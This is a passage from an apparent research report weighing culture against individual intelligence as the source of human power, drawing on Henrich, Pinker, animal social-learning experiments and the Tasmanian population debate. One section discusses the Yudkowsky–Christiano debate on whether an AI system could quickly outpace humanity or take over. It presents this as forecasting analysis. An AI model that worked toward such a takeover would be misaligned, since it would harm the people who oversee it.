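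Henrich says that any local adolescent could have found water, made traps and fishing hooks, and hunted. Burke and Wills were, as far as we know, no less intelligent than those adolescents, but they had not grown up among people who knew the place.

These stories show that a few intelligent adults can't reliably reinvent a local way of life in a few months, but they have weaknesses as evidence. Henrich chose expeditions that ended badly, and nobody seems to have counted the travellers who survived by working things out for themselves. The BBC also blames poor leadership, bad planning and bad luck. Franklin's men needed far more food from their surroundings than a small Inuit hunting party would have. And the failures don't explain how the first people to reach the Arctic or central Australia learned to live there. They had no locals to copy, so somebody had to discover what worked.

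### Recipes that nobody understands

Poisonous foods provide a sharper test, because Pinker and Henrich both use them as evidence. Pinker lists the removal of plant poisons among the achievements of human reasoning. Henrich thinks that many methods of removing them developed without anyone understanding how they worked.

The preparation of bitter manioc, a starchy root, supports Henrich's view. The root contains cyanide, and people make it edible by a long process of leaching and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that cyanide does serious harm over the long term even in amounts too small to taste. A clever cook who skipped the last steps would save hours of work, the food would taste fine, and nobody would fall ill that week. Everything the cook could observe would suggest that the steps were pointless, but the family would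 be slowly poisoning itself, so people do better when they follow the recipe without question.

The armadillo hunters, by contrast, knew within minutes whether the trick with the vine had worked. People can reason their way to a good technique when its results are quick and visible, but they have to rely on tradition when the results are slow and hidden. I expect any foraging society to need both reasoning and tradition, in proportions nobody has estimated well, so neither example can be generalised to all human know-how.

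### How long would genes alone have taken?

In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, Perreault (2026) estimated how much culture sped up the spread of humans by calculating how long an ordinary mammal lineage would have needed to cover as much of the Earth. According to ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* (2026), he gathered range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and grouped them into genera, families and orders. He then worked out how the size of a group's range relates to its age, its number of species and the variety of its body sizes. Based on those relationships, a lineage would need about 88 million years to reach a range of 51 million square miles, which humans reached in about 300,000 years. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* adds that the lineage would have split into some 2,200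 species along the way, while humans spread as a single species.

The exact figure deserves some caution because people occupy about as much land as all other mammals combined, so Perreault had to apply his relationships at the very edge of the data. The general conclusion is safer, and it agrees with his earlier paper, *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), which found that technologies change faster than animals' bodies do, even after correcting for how change looks faster over short periods.

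But the estimate does little to settle the argument between Pinker and Henrich, because it compares genetic change with everything else. Pinker also thinks the Inuit owe their life in the Arctic much more to parkas, kayaks and harpoons than to their genes, so he would expect the same result. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that the secret could instead turn out to be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some mixture.

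### Why did it take so long?

The slow start of technology counts against the idea that a big brain is enough to explain human power. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) gives a rough timetable. The oldest known stone tools date from 3.3 million years ago, and more complex tools such as handaxes from 1.76 million. Tools with handles became common from about 300,000 years ago, around the time our species appeared. Kits for processing ochre, a pigment, date from 100,000 years ago, and cave paintings in Indonesia from 44,000. Farming began only in the last 12,000 years or so, and powered industry in the last 300.

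Human numbers began a steady rise about 50,000 years ago. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* suggests that the climate had become unusually changeable, which favoured large-brained animals with a lot of culture, and that the growing population then produced more innovations. Another explanation is that a mutation made people more creative, but the paper points out that Neanderthal innovation seems to have sped up at about the same time. A change in the brain remains possible, because skulls record a brain's size much better than its wiring, but it isn't needed to explain farming or industry.

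The delay is also a problem for the cultural view, because people could presumably learn from one another throughout those 300,000 years, yet their technology improved very slowly for most of that time. Accumulation may start slowly because early inventors have few ideas to combine, or it may need other conditions, such as a stable climate or enough people in contact. Migliano and Vinicius argue that hunter-gatherers' loose hierarchies, and their habit of moving between camps of unrelated people, created the conditions for careful copying and teaching to evolve.

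### What Alice and Bob show

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary modern American who has a weaker mind but a richer society, so the comparison mixes the effects of mind and society. If Alice had grown up in Bob's city, she could order the same drinks as he does and might earn more money. If Bob had grown up in Alice's band, he would be fetching water as she does. Swapping their societies would change almost everything about what they can do, much more than swapping their minds would.

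The comparison shows that, among humans, a person's society can matter far more to their power than their own intelligence. We can't infer anything from it about minds outside the human range. A chimpanzee living in Bob's flat would be surrounded by the same technology and could do very little with it. Human-level intelligence therefore gives a great deal of power to someone with access to a modern society, even though AI Impacts says that on its own it gets you "nearly nothing".

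The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of culture. Grace notes that Bob benefits from better coordination as well as accumulated knowledge. Alice might attend an occasional gathering of several tribes, while Bob has banks, instant messages and millions of people to trade with. Grace argues only that neither benefit is individual intelligence, so she doesn't need to separate them. But explaining what gives a mind power does require separating them, since a hermit with a perfect library would have the knowledge without the trading partners.

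### What culture still needs from individual minds

Defenders of individual intelligence reply to Henrich by pointing to the human brain, which roughly tripled in size over the last two million years. Pinker stresses that brain tissue uses a lot of energy and that a baby's large head makes birth dangerous. Natural selection would not have favoured such an organ despite these drawbacks unless it did something valuable.

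Henrich agrees, but says that it served to acquire, store and organise culture. He then has to explain how the process started, because a brain for learning culture is of little use until there is plenty of culture to learn, and there can't be plenty until brains are good at learning it. He suggests that living on the ground helped our ancestors solve this problem by freeing their hands and pushing them into larger groups for safety, though he admits that this is speculative. Pinker lists much the same starting conditions: grasping hands, upright walking, a diet that included meat, and life in groups.

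Learning culture also takes intelligence. A learner has to judge whom to copy, work out what a teacher is trying to do, and remember a long series of steps. This report counts the ability to learn as part of intelligence, so an animal that evolved to be much better at learning from others evolved to be more intelligent. Henrich's slogan is too strong under that definition. He has a better case against the narrower claim that people succeed by inventing solutions for themselves.

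Somebody also has to come up with the improvements, or at least notice them. Even *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, which defends the cultural niche, gives individual creativity and selective copying "a key role". It argues that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce things that no single genius could invent. The paper clip and the dinner fork, simple as they are, went through a series of inferior versions first.

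### Was cultural accumulation a one-time threshold?

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, about how abruptly AI would become powerful. In the online discussion that followed, Matthew Barnett used Henrich's account to argue against a sudden takeover. Barnett thinks that individual humans are cleverer than individual chimpanzees, but that our power comes from technology and culture that could build up over time. A species can go a long time without accumulating any culture. Once it can accumulate even a little, its power grows explosively. But that step happens only once, and accumulating culture slightly faster brings no comparable jump.

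Barnett concludes that an AI system slightly better than people at building on knowledge would join the existing economy rather than found its own civilisation, as humans did when they left other animals behind. It would be like a brilliant professor or a worker whom employers could easily copy. It might greatly speed up progress without suddenly producing a technology far beyond everyone else's.

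Another participant accepted that accumulation had been the bottleneck for humans but doubted that it would be one for AI. People accumulate knowledge slowly largely because they sleep, lose mental flexibility with age, die, and can't run extra copies of themselves. A machine with none of these limits might accumulate it much faster. Barnett's argument covers only a slight improvement, so it does not rule this out.

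Others in the discussion thought that the right account of human history hardly matters for forecasting AI, because AI doesn't have to develop the way humans did. They cited Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had argued that humans needed social learning because their brains are small and their lives short. Developers can enlarge an AI model much more easily than evolution could enlarge a brain, and the model doesn't have to die. Shah still expected AI systems to learn from others in practice, because that would give them access to what humans already know.

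AI need not repeat human history, but the source of human power still affects what to look out for. If individual reasoning gave humans their power, the abilities of the best AI system matter most. If accumulated culture did, it matters more what AI systems can inherit, whether they can add to it, and who else has the same knowledge. Grace warns that training on human writing may not give AI systems everything people inherit from their culture, because people also pass on knowledge through habits, personal contact and the design of things like factories.

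### How far do the two views conflict?

Henrich's and Pinker's views conflict less than you would expect from their slogans. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, describes Henrich's target as the view that humans succeeded through "raw intelligence", which is cruder than Pinker's theory. Pinker says that language lets people build on others' discoveries without repeating the work. He also says that there is no need to give cultural evolution a primary role, "other than what we call 'history'", but that is a large exception because the growth of knowledge over generations is a big part of history.

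Pinker and Henrich do disagree about how techniques improve. Pinker emphasises people who understand what they are doing, while Henrich emphasises selective copying, which can work without understanding. The manioc recipe and the armadillo hunt suggest that both happen. Pinker and Henrich also disagree about what drove the growth of the brain, and the existing evidence can't settle that.

The answer depends on which difference in power needs explaining. People today have vastly more power than people had 50,000 years ago. Accumulated culture, together with the larger and better-organised societies it made possible, explains nearly all of that change, because brains changed little. Humans have more power than chimpanzees partly because they are better at reasoning about causes and much better at learning from each other. Without those abilities, humans would have accumulated little culture.

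## Why does the culture of other animals not give them power?

Other animals also learn from one another. Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, describe humpback whales that smack the water with their tails to corral fish. Researchers first saw only one or two whales do this, but over 26 years the habit spread to 241 of the 653 whales the researchers could recognise, passing between whales that spent time together. In Japan in 1953, a young macaque named Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade, macaques were dipping the potatoes in the sea between bites, perhaps for the flavour.

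Biologists count these as cultures, but neither whales nor macaques have gained much control over anything. In the 1990s Boyd, Richerson and the psychologist Michael Tomasello proposed that animal cultures don't accumulate improvements. Tomasello described a "ratchet effect" in which somebody invents a crude tool, others copy and keep it, and eventually somebody improves it, so that each generation starts where the last one stopped. Until about ten years ago, most researchers accepted that other animals have traditions but no ratchet effect.

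### What counts as cumulative culture?

Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, found that researchers were using the term for several different things. They proposed four core criteria:

1. An individual or group does something new, or does something old in a new way.
2. Others learn it from them.
3. It improves performance, for example by bringing in more food.
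4. All this happens repeatedly, so that performance keeps improving.

Meerkats don't repeatedly improve on what they learn from each other. Pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs that experimenters had introduced, but no meerkat then found a better way to handle an egg.

Homing pigeons meet all four criteria. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, one pigeon flew home from the same place 12 times alone, then 12 times with a partner new to the route. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with another newcomer, and repeated this over five "generations". The final pairs flew shorter routes than single birds or unchanging pairs that had flown the route repeatedly.

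Human culture usually does more than this, and Mesoudi and Thornton list five further features, which they call extended criteria. Later skills can depend on earlier ones, as calculus does on arithmetic. One tradition can split into several, and people can combine parts of different traditions. People can also put an invention to a new use, as shipbuilders did when they hung rudders on iron hinges that smiths had first made for castle and cathedral doors. And an invention can create new problems worth solving, as the car did for makers of rubber tyres. In 2018 Mesoudi and Thornton knew of no other species that met any of the extended criteria.

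They suspect that only these extended features explain human success, since pigeons meet the core criteria but don't dominate the Earth. A pigeon's route can improve only until it is a straight line.

### The three-stage puzzle box

The best-known experiment supporting the older view is in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012). It used a box that gave better rewards at each of three stages. Sliding a door released a piece of carrot, pressing a button let the door slide further and release some apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still and release a grape. Children aged three and four got stickers instead, which were larger and more attractive at each stage. The table leaves out four groups of chimpanzees that had a trained demonstrator.

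| | Number tested | Hours with the box | Got as far as stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35, in eight groups | 2.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33, in four groups | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys | one group of about 20 | 53 | 2 | 0 |

The trained demonstrators made little difference to the other chimpanzees. The children worked on the box together. They copied each other, gave each other instructions such as "push that button there" 23 times, and 215 times handed over stickers they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin gave food away. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instructions or stickers from other children, or had mostly copied what they saw others do. Seven of the eight who made no progress had no such support. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture needs teaching, imitation and helpfulness together. They found no support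 for other explanations, such as high-ranking animals hogging the box or idle ones stealing the rewards.

Success correlated with social support, but that doesn't show that the support caused it. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and a colleague, quoted in *Is sharing the key to advanced society?* (2012), warned that something unmeasured might explain both, such as the ability to sense that a companion needs help. The children also worked for different rewards than the other animals did. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner wondered whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy.

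A more serious problem is that Dean and colleagues never tested whether a child could solve the box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) ran that test in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* and found that children could reach the last stage without any social support. The children in the original experiment may still have learned faster by helping each other, but the box did not require them to build anything a single child couldn't. The gap between children and chimpanzees remains, but part of it could come from how well individual children and apes handle a three-stage problem.

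### Learning what no individual invents

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others something they don't discover by themselves. Many researchers had thought only humans could.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a two-tab box containing sugar water. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by putting extra sugar under the blue tab and later taking it away. They then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators, and five learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step.

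All five bees that learned had watched a demonstrator squeeze past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose partner pushed the tabs separately learned. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing brought the first step close enough to the reward for a bee to connect them, and that a bee following close behind its partner ended up squeezing too, without needing to imitate. So the bees learned from others what they had failed to learn alone, but they may have learned it as one action instead of two.

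The chimpanzee experiment addressed a dispute over whether apes copy know-how from one another. Claudio Tennie and others hold that they don't. In their view, another ape's activity may draw an ape's attention to a nut and a stone, but each ape works out for itself how to crack the nut. They call the set of things an animal could work out this way its "zone of latent solutions". As evidence, they cite captive apes that invented nut-cracking with nobody to copy.

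van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a kind of vending machine into each of two forested enclosures in Zambia, home to 66 chimpanzees in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring and put the ball in. The chimpanzees tried many times over three months and never succeeded. The machines stayed for eight more months, during which caretakers never found a ball inside. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next two months 14 others learned the trick, and each had seen it work at least nine times first. The more successes a chimpanzee had watched, the sooner it tended to learn.

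The statistical analysis favours social learning, but puts its share of the cases anywhere from 18.5% to 100%. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also concede that they can't say exactly what the chimpanzees learned. The animals might have needed only to see that balls matter and go in the drawer, without copying the movements. Even so, it is hard to maintain that chimpanzees can learn from others only what they would have invented anyway. Likewise, in an earlier experiment that Whiten and Rutz describe, no chimpanzee in the control groups solved a two-step food puzzle, but the solution spread in groups with a trained demonstrator.

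### Toolsets in the wild

Some wild chimpanzees use several tools in sequence. In the Congo region, they dig a tunnel to an underground termite nest with a strong stick. Then they pull a plant stem through their teeth to fray the end into a brush, press the brush to a point, and thread it down the tunnel to fish for termites. The technique looks like the result of successive improvements, but sticks rot, so there is little archaeological evidence of earlier versions.

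*Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) used genes to trace some of the history of how skills spread between chimpanzee communities. Female chimpanzees usually move to a new community when they mature and could bring skills with them, and their descendants carry genetic traces of the move. According to the University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, the study compared these traces with foraging habits at 35 sites across Africa, sorting the habits into those that need no tools, a simple tool or a whole toolset. Toolsets had the strongest links to past migration, as one would expect if chimpanzees rarely invent them and mostly get them from other groups. Where one site had a toolset and another had only its simpler parts, the two sites also tended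 to be genetically connected, which suggests that chimpanzees built the complex version from the simple one.

This evidence is indirect, since nobody watched a toolset grow. Related groups might also share inborn tendencies, though it isn't obvious why that would produce the strongest links for the most complex tools. Together with the pigeon evidence, the toolsets make it doubtful that accumulation itself is uniquely human. Gunasekaram and colleagues call the chimpanzee version "incipient" and attribute this partly to limited contact between groups.

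### From one trick to a technology

The two 2024 experiments show that an animal can learn a technique it couldn't have invented itself, which accumulation requires, but they don't show accumulation. In both, humans supplied the invention by training the first animal. The other animals learned one fixed technique, and neither experiment tested whether they could add a third step or adapt the technique to another purpose. Bridges and colleagues also didn't test whether box-opening would last in a colony.

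Laboratory experiments on people have a similar weakness. They last a few hours, and volunteers typically try to improve a paper aeroplane or a tower of spaghetti. Mesoudi and Thornton found that such experiments usually meet the core criteria but seldom examine whether people combine traditions or find new uses for things, so the laboratory results alone wouldn't show much difference between humans and pigeons.

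Wild chimpanzees are better evidence than laboratory studies that animal culture has a limit. They have used tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions, according to Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?*, and their most elaborate known technologies involve a few sticks or stones. Even slow cumulative improvement should have produced more in that time if nothing was blocking it.

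### Culture that does not stop

Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that human culture can keep producing new kinds of improvement, while animal cultures can accumulate improvements only up to a point.

*What sets human culture apart from other animals?* reaches this conclusion by comparing human culture with animal cultures and with two other kinds of non-genetic inheritance in animals. One is epigenetic inheritance, the passing on of chemical changes that affect how genes work, and the paper's example is locusts. The other is parental effects, in which something about a parent or its behaviour shapes the offspring, and the example is leafcutter ants. A young leafcutter queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus with her to start a new colony, and after millions of years of this the farmed fungus differs genetically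 from its wild relatives.

If animals share some feature of human culture, that feature can't by itself explain why only humans became dominant. Morgan and Feldman reject both accumulation and accurate transmission on these grounds. They then consider seven other features:

- **Passing on what one acquires in life.** Genes mostly can't do this, but a chimpanzee that has learned to use a vending machine can pass on the skill.
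- **The routes of inheritance.** People can learn from anyone, whereas genes come from parents. The chimpanzees in Zambia learned from unrelated adults too.
- **Variation that isn't random.** People aim their changes at improvement, while mutations are blind. But an animal that experiments until it gets food also does better than chance.
- **Effects on the individual, on the success of its genes, and on the course of evolution.** These are three separate proposals. Leafcutters' inherited fungus feeds the colony and has changed the evolution of another species, so such effects aren't peculiar to human culture.
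- **The scope of what can be inherited.** Morgan and Feldman choose this one. Human culture can pass on an apparently unlimited range of behaviour, and the animal systems they examined can't.

A weakness of this comparison is that a feature animals have to a small degree may still matter a great deal when humans have much more of it. Chimpanzees, for example, can learn from unrelated adults, but most meet few adults in a lifetime.

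Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, also think that only humans have open-ended culture. They distinguish "tall" culture, in which each tradition has been improved many times, from "wide" culture, which has many different traditions. Chimpanzee culture is fairly wide, with dozens of local customs, but it isn't tall. Borg and colleagues add that human culture was once bounded too, and became open-ended only recently in evolutionary terms. That fits how slowly early stone technology changed.

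But calling human culture "open-ended", meaning that it has no limit, mainly describes how it differs from chimpanzee culture. It doesn't explain what holds chimpanzees back.

### What causes the ceiling?

Researchers have traditionally blamed inaccurate copying. If learners make too many mistakes, they lose improvements as fast as others invent them. Experiments on people give this some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, reports that groups accumulate more improvements when they can teach or talk. But Whiten and Rutz cite an estimate that house finches copied the elements of their songs with more than 99.9% accuracy over 44 years, and finches have no technology. A song may be easier to copy than a tool, because a listener hears all of it. Even so, the finches show that accurate copying is not enough, because it preserves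 improvements but does not produce them.

Teaching doesn't cleanly separate humans from other animals either. Some insects, birds and mammals teach, if teaching means any behaviour that helps another animal learn. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) notes that these species are spread across the family tree with no obvious pattern. Human teaching may also be partly a result of human culture, since teaching is more worthwhile when there is more to teach.

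Language is a stronger candidate, because no other animal has anything close to it and every instance of teaching that Dean and colleagues recorded used words. Colagè and d'Errico tried to date its effects by judging how people would have had to pass on each of 103 Stone Age skills and practices. They concluded that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and some words, by 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. However, they inferred the means of communication from the difficulty of the skills, so their dates aren't independent evidence that language made the skills possible.

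Short or solitary lives explain some cases. Most octopuses live only a year or two, and a mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so her young cannot learn from her. Bumblebee colonies in cool climates last a single year, and the young queens that survive the winter may have learned little from the workers. But chimpanzees, elephants and many whales live for decades among relatives of all ages, and their cultures have stayed limited too.

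Chimpanzees may also be too reluctant to give up a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to open a box, then showed them a quicker one. Only a small minority switched at first, but most did once the researchers made the old method much less efficient. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave 167 children aged three to five a similar choice, and most switched without the old method being made less efficient. Dean and colleagues had seen no sign that chimpanzees stopped exploring once they had a solution, so this reluctance is probably only part of the explanation.

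Morgan and Feldman suggest that the culture of other animals is limited by their ability to plan. Morgan told Arizona State University that animals may find it hard to imagine long sequences of actions, or subgoals, which are steps taken only to make a later step possible. He gave the example of cooking breakfast for his sons. He has to fetch the pots, combine the ingredients in the right order and stir until the food is thick enough, and each of these stages has smaller steps. If animals can hold only short plans in mind, their culture can include only short techniques, however well they copy each other.

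The bees fit this idea, since they learned the two steps only when a demonstrator merged them. The chimpanzees fit it less well, because the 14 that mastered the vending machine carried out a sequence with several unrewarded steps, and termite fishing in the Congo has at least as many. So chimpanzees can form subgoals, and the proposal has to be that they reach a limit at some greater depth, which nobody has yet measured. Language might also matter, because a word for a subgoal could make a long plan easier to remember and pass on.

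The planning hypothesis gives individual intelligence a larger role in human power than Henrich's account suggests. If limited planning stops chimpanzee culture from growing, then chimpanzees lack powerful culture partly because they lack a certain kind of intelligence. *The elephant in the room* similarly argues that researchers have concentrated on imitation and neglected the reasoning that produces improvements. Likewise, the chimpanzees in Zambia learned the trick once someone showed them, but none had invented it in 11 months.

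An experimenter could test whether planning or copying limits chimpanzees by having a trained demonstrator show them every task and adding one subgoal to the tasks at a time. If the chimpanzees always failed at about the same number of subgoals, however often they watched and however simple each movement was, poor copying would probably not be the cause.

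## How much does the number of connected minds matter?

Most chimpanzees can learn from only a few adults, while a person in a large society can learn, directly or through others, from millions. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) points out that a large population is less likely to lose a technique by bad luck, so this difference could matter even if every learner were equally clever.

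Henrich calls a population of connected minds a "collective brain". What a society can invent and remember depends on how many minds it has, how well they are connected, and how good each one is. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a mathematical model of this idea, in which a population that is too small loses difficult skills generation after generation, even though everyone copies the most skilled person available.

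### Henrich's model

Suppose N people practise a skill, such as making fishing nets, and we score each person's ability. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, because they misremember steps or don't see why a step matters. But learners vary by an amount β, and occasionally a lucky mistake or an experiment makes one of them better than the person they copied. Both α and β depend on the skill as well as the learners. For example, a net is harder to copy than a club, so it has a larger α.

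Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Statisticians often use it for extreme events such as floods. Its average lies above its peak by β times ε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The change in average skill then follows in three steps:

1. The best of N people is better than the average person by β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.
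2. Learners who copy the best person most often fall short by α. Their average shortfall is a little smaller, α − βε, because the few lucky ones pull the average up.
3. The new average is therefore higher than the old one by the expert's lead minus the average shortfall:

Change in average skill per generation = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill improves if the expert's lead exceeds what learners lose in copying. The two are equal when the population, N, is e^(α/β − ε), and skill decays in smaller populations. If α is 7 and β is 1, for example, the threshold is about 616 people. With those values, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the expert, so a small population often has nobody who does.

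| Number of learners | Expert's lead over the average | Average loss in copying | Change per generation | Chance that someone surpasses the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.70 | 6.42 | −0.72 | 24% |
| 616 | 6.42 | 6.42 | 0 | 43% |
| 4,000 | 8.29 | 6.42 | +1.87 | 97% |

Each extra learner matters less and less in this model. Going from 100 learners to 1,000 raises the rate of improvement by as much as going from one million to ten million. But the threshold depends heavily on the skill. If α rises from 7 to 8, the population needs nearly 1,700 learners instead of 616. If β rises from 1 to 2 with α still at 7, it needs only 19, because learners who vary more produce more lucky successes.

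Two populations of different sizes would have very different technology after enough generations, even if everyone in them were equally clever. The population threshold exists because people copy one another imperfectly, which need not be true of AI models, since developers can copy them exactly.

### Did Tasmanians lose technology?

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago rising seas cut them off, leaving them 200 km from the nearest mainland. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that a typical skill had 800 to 1,000 learners among them, since men and women did different work and he excludes children and older people.

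Henrich argues that a drop in the number of learners made the Tasmanians lose their more difficult skills. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians also had no fitted winter clothing, fish hooks, nets or spear-throwers, though they may never have had some of these. Their stone tools got slightly better over the same period. Henrich's model allows for this, because a population can be too small to maintain a hard skill but still large enough to improve an easy one.

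The cold, wet climate doesn't seem to be the reason. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in an even colder place and ate similar food. They sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Unlike the Tasmanians, they had stayed in contact with the continent to their north.

Critics doubt that Tasmanian technology became simpler at all. Henrich had contrasted the Tasmanians' two dozen or so tools with "hundreds" more on the mainland. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, traced that contrast to a rough guess that lumped several mainland peoples together. They compared the tools that five Aboriginal peoples used to get food, counted in the same way for each:

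| People | Kinds of tool | Parts in all the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

Collard and his colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but not exceptional. They are right about the kinds of tool, but the number of tool parts fits Henrich's account better than they acknowledge, since the Tasmanians had less than half as many as any of the last three peoples. The Tiwi, who had about as few parts as the Tasmanians, lived on two islands and had little contact with the mainland. But five peoples are too few to establish a pattern.

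The critics' argument about the bone tools is better. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, say that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are much harder to make. A population large enough to keep making these should also have been able to keep making bone points.

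The bone points may have been one part of a larger technique. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues note in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people who forget how to make bowstrings have no more use for arrows. Tasmanians may likewise have used the points to sew warm clothes and given them up once nobody could sew well. Or they may have stopped needing such clothes, as Collard and colleagues suggest. We can't determine from the bones alone whether the skill or the need disappeared first.

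The evidence about fishing is no clearer. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans described Tasmanians as disgusted by the idea of eating fish. But one archaeologist thinks the older bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that people kept butchering seals after the fish bones stopped, and that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. Others argue that people with plenty of seals and shellfish had no reason to fish.

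Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the model. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, it would not be an independent test, because Henrich designed the model with this case in mind.

### Do larger populations have more complex tools?

Anthropologists have tried to test this by comparing societies. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd examined the fishing gear of ten farming and fishing peoples in Oceania. According to Collard and colleagues, Kline and Boyd found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more parts per tool, even after allowing for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each people.

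*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same in 40 farming and herding groups from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. Population size alone accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. Rainfall and temperature, used as proxies for how risky the food supply was, explained hardly any additional variation.

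The 2016 review by Collard and Vaesen's group found that population size did not predict how complex hunter-gatherers' technology was once researchers controlled for the environment. This held in samples of 20 groups worldwide, 49 groups from several continents and 85 groups in western North America. Hunter-gatherers had more complex equipment where the food supply was riskier, perhaps because specialised tools make a hunt less likely to fail. In Texas, the variety of stone points over more than 12,000 years followed global temperature, not population.

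The review counts six studies against the population hypothesis and two in favour. Henrich and colleagues object that three of the six use the same or very similar data, and that another, about Californians who switched from nets to hooks, doesn't test the hypothesis. So the evidence is less one-sided than six to two, though the larger hunter-gatherer samples still count against a simple link.

Their main objection is that these studies measured the wrong thing. N in the model is the number of people who learn from one another, and a head count of one tribe is a poor measure of N if its members often visit, trade with and marry their neighbours. Collard's group answers that the studies of farmers mostly used the same sort of head count and found a link anyway. But this answer works only if head counts are equally misleading for farmers and hunter-gatherers. They will be more misleading for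 hunter-gatherers if hunter-gatherers mix more with their neighbours than farmers do. Henrich can't use this point as evidence for his model, though, until somebody measures how much each group mixes. The anthropologist Dwight Read makes a harsher criticism in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, where he says that models of this kind plainly contradict the data on hunter-gatherers.

Population size may also matter only above a certain level. The largest hunter-gatherer group in the sample of 20 had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming groups were much larger. Collard and colleagues mention this possibility in their 2013 paper and also suggest that hunter-gatherers may have stronger customs of sharing information, which would make up for small populations.

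The farmers' results don't show that Henrich's mechanism is the cause, either. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets far more practice than someone who also has to farm, so technology could improve even though fewer people learn each craft. Population size would still matter, but through the division of labour. Cause and effect could also run the other way, with better tools making a society larger. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* notes that innovations such as farming and medicine directly change population size.

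### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the size of each group themselves, so better tools can't have caused a group to be larger. Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and those in larger groups made better ones. Every group had been shown how to make both a simple tool and a complex one that earned more, but small groups were much more likely to permanently lose the ability to make the complex one. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues found that learners with more demonstrators were better at maintaining skills in image editing and knot-tying.

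Fay, De Kleine and colleagues suspected that these experiments had made it too easy to find the best person to copy (*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, 2019). Derex's participants saw a ranking by score and could pick one person's work to look at. Muthukrishna's could see how well each of five demonstrators had done and mostly chose to watch just one.

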